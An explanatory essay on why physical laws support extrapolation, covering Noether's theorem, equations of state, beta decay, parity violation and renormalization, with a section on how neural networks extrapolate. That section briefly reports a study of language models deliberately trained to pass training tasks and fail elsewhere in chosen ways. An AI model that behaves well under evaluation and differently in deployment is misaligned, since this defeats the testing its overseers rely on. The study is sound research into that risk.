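# Conservation laws, symmetries and constitutive relations as the basis for extrapolation in physical science, and whether neural networks have anything similar

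## What a physical prediction is made of

Extrapolation in physical science means predicting what a system will do under conditions in which nobody has tested it. Climate scientists predict how an atmosphere with twice the carbon dioxide will behave, planetary scientists work out the density of iron at the centre of the Earth, and weapons laboratories vouch for nuclear warheads that their governments have agreed not to test. All of them combine a small set of general laws, such as the conservation of energy, which have held in every experiment so far, with a much larger stock of facts about particular materials, such as how stiff a steel is or how much a gas heats up under compression. Scientists have to measure or calculate those facts separately for each material. How far to trust a prediction depends on how much of it comes from the laws and how much from the material data.

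A *regime* is a range of conditions (pressures, temperatures, energies, kinds of input) within which someone has tested a description or intends to use it. The rule that a spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch has a limited regime, because a spring stretched far enough deforms permanently. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that every branch of physics has such limits and that students learn them together with the theory. *Interpolation* means predicting between tested conditions, and *extrapolation* means predicting beyond them. Someone who has measured a spring's pull at stretches of one, two and three centimetres interpolates to get the pull at two and a half, and extrapolates to get the pull at thirty.

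Extending a trend is the crudest way to extrapolate. The historical chapter *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, named after the 1922 book by the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, gives an example. An observer on the shore sees the water rising at one metre per second as a wave comes in, extends that rate over the six hours between low and high tide, and forecasts a rise of about 20 km.

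British weather forecasters of Richardson's day kept an index of old weather maps, looked for one that resembled the current map, and assumed that the atmosphere would behave as it had then. Richardson objected that astronomers do not work like this. The sun, moon and planets never return to exactly the same arrangement, yet the Nautical Almanac gives their future positions with great accuracy because its makers calculate from differential equations. A catalogue of past cases helps only with new cases that resemble them, whereas an astronomer can apply the law of gravity to an arrangement that has never occurred.

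### The ingredients

In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes wrote that a rational forecast needs accurate knowledge of the atmosphere's starting state, or *initial conditions*, and of the laws by which one state develops from another. A forecaster also needs *boundary conditions*, which describe what happens at the edges of the system, such as the heat that enters the air from the sea. The laws supply neither set of conditions, and mistakes in either can ruin a forecast whose equations are sound. Richardson's trial forecast gave a pressure change of 145 hectopascals in six hours, about a seventh of the total atmospheric pressure and roughly a hundred times too large. His starting data contained fast, meteorologically unimportant oscillations, and he multiplied the momentary rate of change by six hours, as if that rate would stay constant.

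The laws come in two closely related forms. A *conservation law* states that some quantity, such as energy, stays the same in an isolated system whatever happens inside it. An isolated box will contain the same energy tomorrow as it does today, even if nobody knows whether its contents have burned, frozen or exploded. A *symmetry* is a change that leaves the laws unchanged, such as moving a laboratory ten metres to the left or repeating an experiment next week.

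In *Invariant Variation Problems* (Noether, 1918), the German mathematician Emmy Noether proved how the two forms connect. Her theorem applies to systems whose equations of motion follow from an *action*, a number that physicists compute for every conceivable path of a system by adding up a function called the Lagrangian over time. Slightly changing the path the system actually takes leaves the action unchanged, to first approximation. The theorem states that every continuous symmetry of the action has a corresponding conserved quantity. A symmetry is continuous if the change it involves can be as small as one likes, as with a rotation but not a mirror reflection. Symmetry under shifts in space gives conservation of momentum, and symmetry under rotation gives conservation of angular momentum.

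Conservation of energy corresponds to symmetry under shifts in time. Suppose the Lagrangian L of a single particle depends on its position x and velocity v but not directly on time. Then L changes along the path at the rate dL/dt = (∂L/∂x)v + (∂L/∂v)(dv/dt). The equation of motion is ∂L/∂x = d/dt(∂L/∂v), and substituting it turns the right-hand side into d/dt(v ∂L/∂v). So v ∂L/∂v − L is constant. For a particle of mass m in a potential V, the Lagrangian is ½mv² − V(x), and the constant quantity is ½mv² + V(x), the ordinary energy. An example shows the same connection without algebra. If gravity weakened every night, lifting a weight at night would take less energy than the weight released by falling at noon, and repeating the cycle would produce energy without limit.

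Noether's theorem takes the symmetry as its premise. Whether nature has that symmetry remains a matter for experiment.

The remaining ingredient is the *constitutive relation*, a rule for how a particular material responds, which the conservation laws do not supply. Examples include the proportionality between a spring's stretch and its pull, and the viscosity of an oil. For a gas, the important one is the *equation of state*, which links pressure, density, and temperature or energy.

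### Three laws, four unknowns

The constitutive relation is needed because the conservation laws alone give fewer equations than there are unknowns. A gas flowing along a straight pipe, without friction or heat conduction, has four unknowns at each point and moment: the density ρ, the velocity u, the pressure p, and the internal energy e, which is the energy of the molecules' random motion per unit of mass. The three conservation laws, for mass, momentum and energy, have the same form. The amount of each quantity in a thin slice of the pipe changes by what flows in minus what flows out, and pressure on the slice's two faces also contributes to the changes in momentum and energy. In the table, E = ρe + ½ρu² is the total energy per unit of volume.

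| Relation | Equation | Equations so far | Unknowns so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | ∂ρ/∂t + ∂(ρu)/∂x = 0 | 1 | 2 (ρ, u) |
| Momentum | ∂(ρu)/∂t + ∂(ρu² + p)/∂x = 0 | 2 | 3 (p enters) |
| Energy | ∂E/∂t + ∂(u(E + p))/∂x = 0 | 3 | 4 (e enters) |
| Equation of state | p = p(ρ, e) | 4 | 4 |

Each conservation law introduces a new unknown, so there is always one equation fewer than there are unknowns. This is also true in three dimensions, where there are five conservation equations for six unknowns. Leonhard Euler's original system of 1757 contained only the conservation of mass and momentum, which was not enough to determine the flow of a compressible gas. Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied a further relation in 1816. The online notes *Euler Equations* give the missing equation in the general form shown in the table, with pressure p as some function of density ρ and internal energy e. The conservation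 laws do not determine that function. For a simple gas it is p = (γ − 1)ρe, where γ depends on the gas and is about 1.4 for air and 5/3 for argon.

When a shock wave passes through a simple gas, the density behind it rises by a factor of at most (γ + 1)/(γ − 1), however strong the shock, where γ is the gas's heat capacity ratio. This limit is 6 for air and 4 for argon, although both gases obey the same laws of mass, momentum and energy. Air's usual γ of 1.4 doesn't hold at very high temperatures, because the molecules vibrate and break apart. An engineer who uses 1.4 for very hot air can conserve mass, momentum and energy exactly and still get the density wrong.

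A weather forecast has the same structure on a larger scale. Bjerknes listed seven variables (pressure, temperature, density, humidity and three components of velocity) and matched them with seven equations, including the equation of state. Seven was the right number, but he included the second law of thermodynamics where he needed an equation for the conservation of water.

*Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) gives a general account of predictions built this way. It writes the reliable theory as R(u, τ; r) = 0, where u is the state of the system, r describes the situation, and τ is whatever the theory needs but does not provide. An "embedded model", usually a constitutive relation, supplies τ and is less reliable than the theory. The paper allows extrapolation only if the embedded model is used within the range in which it was calibrated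 and tested.

A constitutive relation tested over a limited range can still support extrapolation, because a system can be new as a whole while the conditions in each part stay within that range. A new building may have a shape and a load that no building has had before. The relation between stress and strain in its beams depends only on local conditions, such as the strain and temperature at each point, and a laboratory can test a small sample of steel under those conditions. The engineer calculates the strains throughout the building, then checks that no beam strains further than the samples did. If one does, the prediction is outside the tested range, however well established the conservation laws are.

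### Bounds and estimates

A *bound* is a limit the true value cannot pass. A *point estimate* is a single best guess at the value. Conservation laws by themselves usually give bounds.

An example from Oliver and colleagues shows the difference. A mass hangs on a spring, with a damper (a piston in fluid) that resists its motion. The task is to predict the top speed of a mass of 5 units after someone pulls it 4 units from its rest position and lets go. The true stiffness of the spring is 3, so the stretched spring stores ½ × 3 × 4² = 24 units of energy. If all of that became kinetic energy, then ½ × 5 × v² = 24 and v would be about 3.1. A damper can only remove energy, so the mass cannot go faster than this, whatever fluid the damper contains. Predicting the actual speed requires a constitutive relation for the damper. With a constant damping coefficient of 0.8, roughly the value that fits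 their data for a lighter mass, the top speed is about 2.7.

Even the bound needed some material data, since the figure of 24 depends on the spring's stiffness and on the spring behaving normally out to a stretch of 4. But the bound needed much less data than the estimate did, and none about how the damper's fluid behaves.

Oliver and colleagues had trouble with the estimate. They had measured positions for masses of 1 and 2 and wanted to extrapolate to 5. When they assumed a constant damping coefficient, the fit looked close, but several of the measurements used for fitting were extremely improbable under the fitted model, so they ruled it out. Knowing that the damper model was wrong did not help them extrapolate, because they could not tell how the error would change with a heavier mass. They then considered that the damper gets warm as it works, which probably alters the fluid. A heavier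 mass should lose its energy more slowly, heat the fluid less, and so make the damping vary less. When they checked this against their data, the spread in the damping coefficient needed to cover the measurements fell from 0.041 for the mass of 1 to 0.023 for the mass of 2. They extrapolated to 5 on that basis, and the true value fell within the range they predicted.

This is a toy example in which the "true" system was a simulation that Oliver and colleagues wrote themselves, so it illustrates the reasoning but is weak evidence that the reasoning works on real machinery. They also acknowledge that if the new conditions introduce a phenomenon that had no visible effect in the tests, no such procedure can detect that the model omits it.

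### Neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called *parameters*. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image or a coded piece of text, and turns them into an answer through many layers of simple arithmetic. The designers choose the arithmetic, and the parameters determine which function it computes. To train the network, engineers start with random parameters, measure the error on a set of examples, calculate a small change to each parameter that would reduce the error, apply the changes, and repeat. In symbols, each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error, ∇L is its slope and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every parameter at every step and know the "equations of motion" of training exactly. But those equations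 do not give researchers a simple statement of how the finished function treats inputs unlike the training data. In the terms used above, an ordinary network is entirely an embedded model, fitted to a tested range, with no reliable theory around it unless its designers build one in.

Many of the simplest neural networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the whole network computes a function made of straight pieces. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, along any direction from the origin, the output of a two-layer network of this kind quickly approaches a straight line once the input leaves the training range. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a network of ten such units on the curve x² between −1 and 4. Its error never exceeded 0.27 in that interval, where the curve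 reaches 16. Outside the interval, a straight line cannot follow the curve. Even the tangent at x = 4 would reach only 64 at x = 10, where the true value is 100.

Rocha and colleagues draw the sweeping conclusion that a model generalizes beyond its training data only if its internal computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. Some trained networks appear to meet this condition. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), researchers trained models on rule-based prompts in which particular symbols tended to fill particular roles, then tested them with the assignments reversed. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 symbols failed when those symbols had always filled the same roles in training. Models with a larger vocabulary passed however strong the association had been, as if they had learned the rule rather than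 the association.

It is hard to tell the two sorts of model apart in advance. Developers finish training language models on selected sets of tasks, which never quite match the conditions of use. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) examines this mismatch using models deliberately trained to score well on the training tasks and fail elsewhere in ways the researchers had chosen. Although the models were artificial, they show that a good training score does not limit how a model can behave outside training.

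Ten cases follow. The first two explain why physicists trust conservation laws in untested conditions and why large-scale predictions are often right even when the small-scale details are unknown. The next cases, on matter at extreme pressure, nuclear weapons, earthquakes and the climate, show how much the laws determined, what people had to measure or assume, and whether those measurements and assumptions stayed within their tested regime. After a neural climate model with energy conservation built in, the remaining cases concern neural networks themselves. They examine whether training leaves anything fixed that limits what a network can do on new inputs and, in the last case, whether one can predict where a strong optimizer (a system that selects actions for how well they achieve some outcome) will end up without predicting its individual actions.

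## Why conservation laws are trusted beyond the conditions in which they were tested

Physicists of the early 1920s had good evidence that energy is conserved in engines, batteries and chemical reactions. But each of those processes involves an enormous number of atoms, and nobody had checked whether energy is conserved in a single collision between two particles. In 1924 the physicists Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that individual events could gain or lose energy and momentum, with both conserved only on average over many events. According to Bonolis's *Walther Bothe and Bruno Rossi* (2011), the physicist Walther Bothe later recalled that the idea contradicted no evidence available at the time.

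Bohr, Kramers and Slater wanted to keep the older picture of light as a continuous wave. Arthur Compton had recently found that X-rays scattering off electrons lose the amount of energy expected from a collision between two particles. But he had measured only the X-rays. If light consists of particles, an electron should recoil at the same instant each time an X-ray scatters. In Bohr, Kramers and Slater's 1924 theory, electrons would recoil only occasionally, with no fixed link to any particular scattered X-ray.

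Bothe and Hans Geiger tested this by passing a narrow X-ray beam through a glass sphere of hydrogen that held two particle counters. One counter responded to recoiling electrons and the other to scattered X-rays, and photographic film recorded the signals from both. Bothe and Geiger counted signals from the two counters as a coincidence if they came within a thousandth of a second of each other. They estimated that the 1924 theory had a 1 in 400,000 chance of producing as many coincidences as they found. Compton and his colleague Simon then used a cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave visible tracks, and found that X-ray scattering conserves energy and momentum. According to *Matrix Mechanics Mis-Prized* (2023), most physicists were glad to see the theory rejected.

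### The missing energy in beta decay

Beta decay, a form of radioactivity, soon gave Bohr a second reason to doubt energy conservation. In beta decay a nucleus emits an electron and becomes the nucleus of another element. The old and new nuclei each have a definite energy, so every decay should release the same amount, and the electron should carry it all away. In 1914 the British physicist James Chadwick found instead that the electrons have a continuous spread of energies. *James Chadwick* (Ecker, 2020) describes how Lise Meitner in Berlin resisted this result for years. She argued that energy conservation required all the electrons to leave the nucleus with the same energy, so some must lose part of it afterwards.

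Ellis and Wooster (1927), in *The average energy of disintegration of radium E*, tested Meitner's explanation. Radium E (bismuth-210) emits electrons with energies up to 1.05 million electronvolts (MeV), most commonly around 0.3 MeV. They placed some in a calorimeter, a vessel that absorbs the electrons and measures the heat. If Meitner was right, the energy that electrons lost on the way out would also turn into heat, and each decay would deliver the full 1.05 MeV. If the electrons left the nucleus with different energies, the heat per decay would equal only their average energy, about 0.39 MeV. The measured heat was 0.344 MeV per decay, according to *Relative-Velocity-Dependent Weber-type Models in Electromagnetism* (2008), an unorthodox paper that quotes the figure. Meitner and her colleague Orthmann repeated the experiment and got the same result. They also ruled out the remaining possibility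 that the missing energy had escaped from the calorimeter as gamma rays.

Bohr now suggested that in the nucleus, too, energy conservation might hold only on average. In December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed an alternative, which he called "a desperate remedy", in his *Open letter to the group of radioactive people*, sent to colleagues meeting in Tübingen. He proposed that the nucleus emits a second particle along with the electron, and that this particle has no electric charge and very little mass and escapes the apparatus undetected. The two particles would share the energy differently each time, but the total would stay the same. Pauli did not dare to publish the idea, and conceded that if such particles existed, someone would probably have seen them already.

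The new particle, soon named the neutrino, also solved a problem that Bohr's proposal did not. An electron has a spin, or built-in angular momentum, of ½ in the units physicists use. In some beta decays, the nuclei before and after the decay both have whole-number spins. An electron alone cannot make up the difference between them, but an electron and a second particle with spin ½ can.

Experimenters could also test Bohr's idea against Pauli's without detecting a neutrino. If energy is conserved only on average, as Bohr proposed, the energy released by a decay should equal the electrons' average energy. If an unseen particle takes a share, as Pauli proposed, it should equal their maximum energy, which an electron reaches when the neutrino gets almost nothing. In 1933 Ellis and Nevill Mott compared two routes by which the isotope thorium C decays to the same final nucleus, one with the beta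 decay first and one with it last. The total energies of the two routes matched when they used the electrons' maximum energy. *Neutrino. History of a unique particle* (2012) likewise gives the released energy as the upper end of the electron spectrum.

Energy conservation thus set an upper bound on the electron's energy, but it did not determine how often an electron would come out with half of that, or a tenth. Predicting that required a theory of the force responsible, now called the weak interaction, which Enrico Fermi supplied in 1933. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls estimated that a nucleus presents a target of about 10⁻⁴⁴ square centimetres to a neutrino, and they concluded that nobody would ever observe a neutrino, as Hadjiivanov recounts in *Neutrino, parity violaton, V-A* (2018). With a target that small, a neutrino would cross hundreds of light years of water, on average,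 before hitting a hydrogen nucleus. Pauli had guessed that it might penetrate ten times as far as a gamma ray, which would be a metre or two.

Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan got around this by putting their detector next to a 700-megawatt nuclear reactor at Savannah River, which produces neutrinos in vast numbers. Occasionally one hits a proton and turns it into a neutron and a positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart. The positron and an electron annihilate, producing gamma rays, and a moment later a cadmium nucleus captures the neutron and gives off more. In June 1956 Reines and Cowan telegraphed Pauli that they had seen both signals, at a rate that agreed with the expected target size of 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ square centimetres.

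Anyone can rescue a conservation law by inventing an invisible carrier for whatever is missing, so a sceptic in 1930 had reason to distrust Pauli's proposal of the neutrino. By 1956 the proposal was much easier to prove wrong, because the neutrino now had a definite spin and almost no mass, and Fermi's theory determined how often it should react with a proton. Reines and Cowan could have found reactions at the wrong rate or none at all.

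### The fall of mirror symmetry

Pauli later defended conservation of parity, and this time he was wrong. The law says that the mirror image of any physical process is also a possible process and happens at the same rate. *Parity* (Forman, 1982) explains it with the problem of telling a being in a distant galaxy which way to turn at the command "Right face!" The being can't see us and we can't send it any objects, so we would have to describe an experiment that comes out differently from its mirror image. Before 1957, physicists believed that no such experiment existed.

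Physicists' belief in parity conservation grew out of atomic physics. In 1924 Otto Laporte found a rule about which energy levels an atom can move between when it emits light, and in 1927 Eugene Wigner proved that the rule follows from the mirror symmetry of electromagnetic forces. Physicists then applied parity conservation to nuclear reactions, beta decay and newly discovered particles. Yang (1957) recalls in *The law of parity conservation and other symmetry laws of physics* that they took its usefulness as further evidence that it was true.

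By 1956, physicists knew of two particles, called theta and tau, that had the same mass and lifetime as far as anyone could measure, but theta decayed into two pions and tau into three. Parity is a label of +1 or −1, and the labels of separate particles multiply. A pion has parity −1, so two pions have +1 and three have −1 (their relative motion complicates the argument without changing the result). If decays conserved parity, theta and tau had to be different particles, and nobody could explain why they were otherwise identical.

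Lee and Yang (1956), in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, reviewed the evidence and found that experiments supported parity to high accuracy for the strong force, which binds nuclei, and for electromagnetism. For the weak interaction, it was "only an extrapolated hypothesis unsupported by experimental evidence". Physicists had done many experiments on beta decay, but the results would have been the same whether or not parity held. Suppose C is the strength of the part of the force that respects mirror symmetry and C′ the strength of a part that doesn't. The usual measurements depended on |C|² and |C′|² separately, so they couldn't show whether C′ was zero. The product CC′, which would reveal it, appears only when experimenters combine their measurements into a quantity that changes sign in a mirror, such as a particle's spin multiplied by its momentum along the spin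 direction, and no one had done this.

Lee and Yang suggested aligning the spins of cobalt-60 nuclei and counting how many electrons come out along the spin and how many against it. Chien-Shiung Wu of Columbia University did this with a low-temperature group at the US National Bureau of Standards. They grew a thin radioactive layer on a crystal and cooled it until a magnetic field could align the nuclei. *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay* (Wu, Ambler and colleagues, 1957) reports that more electrons came out against the spin than along it. The difference faded over about six minutes as the crystal warmed and the nuclei lost their alignment. The number of electrons varied as 1 + α cos θ, where θ is the angle between the spin and the electron's direction, and α was about −0.4. Electrons were therefore more than twice as likely to come out directly against the spin as directly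 along it. Within days, Leon Lederman and two colleagues found a similar asymmetry in muon decay.

Pauli wrote to a friend on 17 January 1957, seven months after the telegram about the neutrino, that he did "not believe that the Lord is a weak left-hander" and was ready to bet a very large sum on a symmetric result. Richard Feynman had offered odds of 50 to 1 against parity violation, though he thought it possible.

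Hadjiivanov notes that Richard Cox and his team at New York University scattered beta rays twice in succession in 1928, and that Cox's student C. T. Chase repeated the work with better equipment in 1930. Their results showed the same left-handedness. Cox and Chase were looking for an analogue of polarized light and did not connect what they saw with parity, and Lee and Yang did not know of their papers. The violation of parity in the weak interaction had therefore appeared in experiments almost thirty years before anyone noticed it.

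### Telling the two laws apart in advance

By 1956, physicists had tested energy conservation roughly everywhere, but parity only in some places. Lee and Yang judged that energy, momentum and electric charge all appeared to be conserved in the weak interaction, and said they could not claim as much for parity or time-reversal symmetry. But this difference in testing doesn't explain why physicists trusted energy conservation in 1930, when beta decay was the only known weak process and the best experiment on it seemed to contradict energy conservation. Judged by test results alone, Bohr, who was willing to give up energy conservation, had at least as good a case as Pauli, who kept it.

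A better guide was how much other physics would have had to change if the law failed. Conservation of energy, momentum and angular momentum each follows from a continuous symmetry. Abandoning energy conservation for the nucleus would have meant abandoning the framework that connected all three, which Bohr was willing to do. Mirror symmetry is not continuous, and Yang points out that it gives no conservation law in classical mechanics and had little practical importance there. Theorists described beta decay with five kinds of coupling between particles, and Lee and Yang added five more to drop parity conservation, without changing the rest of physics.

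At the time, hardly anyone considered parity, or mirror symmetry, less secure than symmetry under shifts in time, shifts in space or rotation. Physicists knew that some symmetries were only approximate, but Yang says they did not expect this of symmetries of space and time, and they counted parity among those. Later results have favoured the distinction. In 1964 experimenters found that the weak interaction also violates the combined symmetry of taking a mirror image and exchanging particles for antiparticles. No laboratory experiment has yet found a violation of symmetry under these shifts or rotations.

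### Where energy conservation should fail

Noether's theorem also shows when to expect energy to change. If the Lagrangian L depends directly on time, as it does in an expanding universe, the energy v ∂L/∂v − L changes at the rate −∂L/∂t, where v is velocity.

Let a(t) be the factor by which distances between far-apart galaxies have grown, and give each galaxy a fixed position x on a grid that stretches with the expansion. For a slow particle of mass m drifting freely across the grid, the Lagrangian is L = ½ma²v², where v is the rate of change of x. L does not depend on x, so symmetry under shifts in space still holds and ∂L/∂v = ma²v stays constant. The particle's speed relative to the galaxies it passes is av, so this speed falls as 1/a and its kinetic energy falls as 1/a². The momentum of light also falls as 1/a, and so does its energy, which is its momentum times a fixed speed. Astronomers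 see this as redshift, a stretching of light towards longer wavelengths. The oldest light we can observe set out when distances between galaxies' grid positions were about 1,100 times smaller, and it has since lost about 99.9% of its energy.

Some physicists say that the lost energy goes into the gravitational field, but general relativity has no agreed definition of total energy for an expanding universe. This doesn't matter in a laboratory, because space inside our galaxy isn't expanding. Even if it were expanding at the universe's rate of about 7% in a billion years, light crossing a ten-metre room would lose less than one part in 10²⁵ of its energy.

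### Limits on charge and baryon number

Conservation of electric charge corresponds to a continuous symmetry, a simultaneous shift in the phase of the quantum waves that describe charged particles. The electron is the lightest charged particle, so it could decay into lighter particles only if charge were not conserved. A tonne of ordinary liquid contains more than 10²⁹ electrons, so physicists can look for extremely rare decays by monitoring a large tank. In 2015 the Borexino collaboration, which ran a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that if electrons decay into a neutrino and a photon at all, they survive for an average of at least 6.6 × 10²⁸ years, compared with about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years for the age of the universe.

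Physicists have also never seen a change in the net number of baryons, the family of heavy particles that includes protons and neutrons. In 2020 the Super-Kamiokande collaboration in Japan put the proton's average lifetime at more than 2.4 × 10³⁴ years for decay into a positron and a pion. That limit is several hundred thousand times longer than Borexino's. Yet many theorists expect baryon conservation to fail eventually, and very few expect charge conservation to. Their greater confidence in charge conservation evidently rests on more than the experimental limits.

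### Constraint or coincidence

The philosopher Marc Lange has proposed another possible basis for trusting conservation laws beyond the conditions in which they were tested. In *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations* (2011), he argues that a conservation law can be either a constraint on every possible force or a coincidence among the forces that actually exist. If energy conservation is a constraint, energy would still have been conserved had nature contained additional kinds of force. If it is a coincidence, gravity and electricity each conserve energy for separate reasons, and an additional force might not conserve it.

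Lange's main example is Archimedes' principle, that water pushes a submerged body upwards with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces. One derivation adds up the pressures on the body's surface, and another uses energy. When a force F slowly lifts a body of mass M through a distance d, an equal volume of water, of mass m, sinks by d to fill the space. The work done is Fd = Mgd − mgd, where g is the strength of gravity, so F is less than the body's weight by mg, the weight of the displaced water. The pressure derivation has to assume that no force sets undisturbed water circulating. If energy conservation is a constraint, it rules out every such force, including any not yet discovered.

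A conservation law that is a constraint would apply to any new forces found in an untested regime, whereas one that is a coincidence would need testing again for each new force. Lange regards baryon number conservation as an unresolved case. It may follow from a deeper symmetry, or it may only reflect the forces that operate at low energies, in which case it could fail at higher ones.

Lange claims only that energy conservation is a constraint if the symmetries of space and time would have remained the same had there been additional forces. Parity shows how hard that condition is to apply. It was a spatial symmetry that gravity and electromagnetism respected but the weak force didn't. A physicist in 1955 who knew Lange's distinction would still have had to guess whether parity conservation was a constraint.

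Andersen (2017), in *A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws*, thinks there may be no fact about whether a conservation law constrains the force laws or merely follows from them. Lange compares the two possibilities to two judges who each give a drug offender five years, either by coincidence or because a statute sets a minimum sentence. Andersen replies that anyone can look up the statute, but physics has no statute book to consult, and the same law can be a constraint in one theoretical setting and a consequence of individual force laws in another. On her view, evidence supports or undermines a whole framework of connected laws, so energy conservation has no separate guarantee in a new regime. Trust in it there should depend on how well the framework has done in similar conditions.

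### Induction

The philosopher David Hume raised a more general doubt. Any argument from tested cases to untested ones assumes that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. The only evidence for that assumption is that it has held before, and relying on that evidence requires the same assumption. No record of successes, however long, can therefore guarantee the next. Calling energy conservation a constraint doesn't help, since the reasons for calling it one also come from past experience. Hume's objection is sound as far as it goes, but it applies equally to energy conservation, parity and the expectation that bread will be nourishing tomorrow, so it doesn't help us decide which law to carry into a new regime.

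In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), the philosopher of science John Norton argues that whether an inference from samples is good depends on particular facts about the subject, not on a general rule. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, we can conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of a pure element generally share a melting point. The same inference fails for wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Critics object that the supporting facts need inductive support themselves, and so on without end. Norton accepts that each fact needs further evidence, but denies that this leads back to a universal rule that nobody can justify.

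In Norton's terms, to justify extending parity conservation from electromagnetism to beta decay, physicists needed some fact about what the two forces have in common, and nobody had established one. Extending energy conservation requires that the laws and the surroundings do not change with time. Astronomers know that this condition is very nearly met over an afternoon but not over billions of years.

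The same approach explains why few physicists worry about energy conservation inside a planet or an exploding nuclear weapon. At the centre of the Earth, where the temperature is probably between 5,000 and 6,000 °C, a typical particle has about half an electronvolt of thermal energy, and in a nuclear explosion it may have around ten thousand. Accelerators have collided protons at more than ten trillion electronvolts. The iron in the core consists of the same nuclei and electrons as iron in a laboratory, interacting through the same forces, so its individual collisions are familiar despite the unfamiliar pressure. But the same reasoning can't determine how strongly iron resists compression at that pressure.

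## Why large-scale predictions often survive ignorance of small-scale detail

Predicting how fast a drop of ink spreads through a glass of water requires one measured number, the diffusion constant, but no knowledge of the shape of a water molecule. Many physical theories work this way, using a few measured constants in place of everything that happens at smaller scales. Physicists can explain in detail why this works for two very different phenomena, the behavior of fluids at their critical point and the beta decay of nuclei. The same explanations help identify cases where small-scale details will decide the outcome.

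### Fluids and magnets with the same exponent

Thomas Andrews introduced the term "critical point" in 1869 for the conditions, about 31 °C and 73 atmospheres, at which liquid and gaseous carbon dioxide become indistinguishable. Below the critical temperature T_c the liquid is denser than the gas, and the difference shrinks to zero as the temperature rises to T_c. In 1895 Pierre Curie noticed that iron loses its magnetization in a similar way as it warms towards what is now called its Curie point. *Introduction to renormalization* (Holovatch, 2018) gives the same formula for fluids and magnets. Close to T_c, the density difference or the magnetization is proportional to (T_c − T)^β, and a smaller exponent β means it vanishes more abruptly.

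The simplest theory, called mean-field theory, treats each atom as if only the average effect of all the others acted on it. It gives β = 0.5 for every fluid and magnet, but experiments give lower values. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* (Pelissetto and Vicari, 2002) lists measurements of 0.324 and 0.327 for simple fluids, and 0.325 and 0.331 for magnets whose atoms can point only up or down along one axis of the crystal. Bringing a fluid ten times closer to T_c shrinks the density difference by a factor of about 2.1, whereas β = 0.5 would give a factor of 3.2.

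One fluid experiment in the list gave 0.341 ± 0.002, which is too far from the others to be due to chance. The formula holds only very near T_c, so including temperatures further away can make the measured exponent slightly wrong, which may have happened here.

The theoretical value comes from the Ising model, a grid in which each site holds a "spin" of +1 or −1 and neighbouring spins have less energy when they are equal. The two values can represent up and down in a magnet, or sites occupied by a molecule (+1) and empty sites (−1) in a fluid. Real molecules don't sit on a grid, and Pelissetto and Vicari call this a crude approximation of a fluid. Yet they put β for the three-dimensional Ising model at 0.3265 ± 0.0003, in line with most of the measurements on both fluids and magnets. Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, have since calculated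 two related exponents, ν = 0.62997097 and η = 0.036297612, which give β = ν(1 + η)/2 = 0.32642.

Physicists call this sharing of exponents *universality*, and a group of systems with the same exponents a universality class. Iron belongs to a different class from carbon dioxide, despite the likeness Curie saw, because the magnetic moments of its atoms can point in any direction. The calculated β for such magnets is about 0.366.

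### Renormalization

In 1966 the physicist Leo Kadanoff proposed an explanation, which Kenneth Wilson developed into a general method called *renormalization*. The method divides the grid into blocks two spins wide and replaces each block with a single spin equal to the majority inside it, choosing at random if there is a tie. It then shrinks the grid until the block spins are as close together as the original spins were, and calculates which forces between them would make every arrangement of block spins exactly as likely as it was in the original grid. The new grid has the same large-scale patterns but different forces, and the procedure can be repeated on it.

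Holovatch demonstrates the idea on a single chain of spins, removing every second spin instead of taking majorities. K is the strength of the force between neighbours divided by the temperature, so the odds of two neighbours agreeing are e^K to e^−K. Summing over the two possible values of a removed spin gives a total weight that is cosh 2K times as large when the remaining spins on either side agree as when they disagree. A direct force K′ between those two spins has the same effect if e^(2K′) = cosh 2K. Starting from K = 1, repeated rounds give 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. Spins far apart in the chain therefore behave independently, and the chain cannot become a magnet at any temperature above absolute zero.

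In two or three dimensions each spin has more neighbours, and at one temperature, the critical temperature, repeated rounds bring the forces to a *fixed point*, where a further round leaves them unchanged. If the temperature differs slightly from this, the deviation grows with each round. The factors in the table follow from the exponents that Pelissetto and Vicari give for the three-dimensional Ising model, and they apply while the deviations are small.

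| Feature of the system | Change when block width doubles | Change after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation from the critical temperature | × 3.0 | × 60,000 |
| Magnetic field | × 5.6 | × 30 million |
| Slowest-fading other detail | × 0.56 | × 0.003 |

Every other detail of the forces fades at least as fast as the one in the last row, so a fluid and a magnet behave alike at large scales near T_c, even though their atoms have little in common.

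The exponent β comes from the same calculation, which uses no property of any particular material. Each doubling multiplies the average magnetization by 1.432, because a majority vote amplifies any imbalance among the spins. It also multiplies the temperature deviation by 3.005, so β = ln 1.432 / ln 3.005, or 0.326.

Universality does not determine the critical temperature, T_c. *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026) points out that small-scale details that fade under renormalization still shift T_c. It is 31 °C for carbon dioxide but 374 °C for water, so physicists have to measure it for each substance or calculate it from the forces between the molecules.

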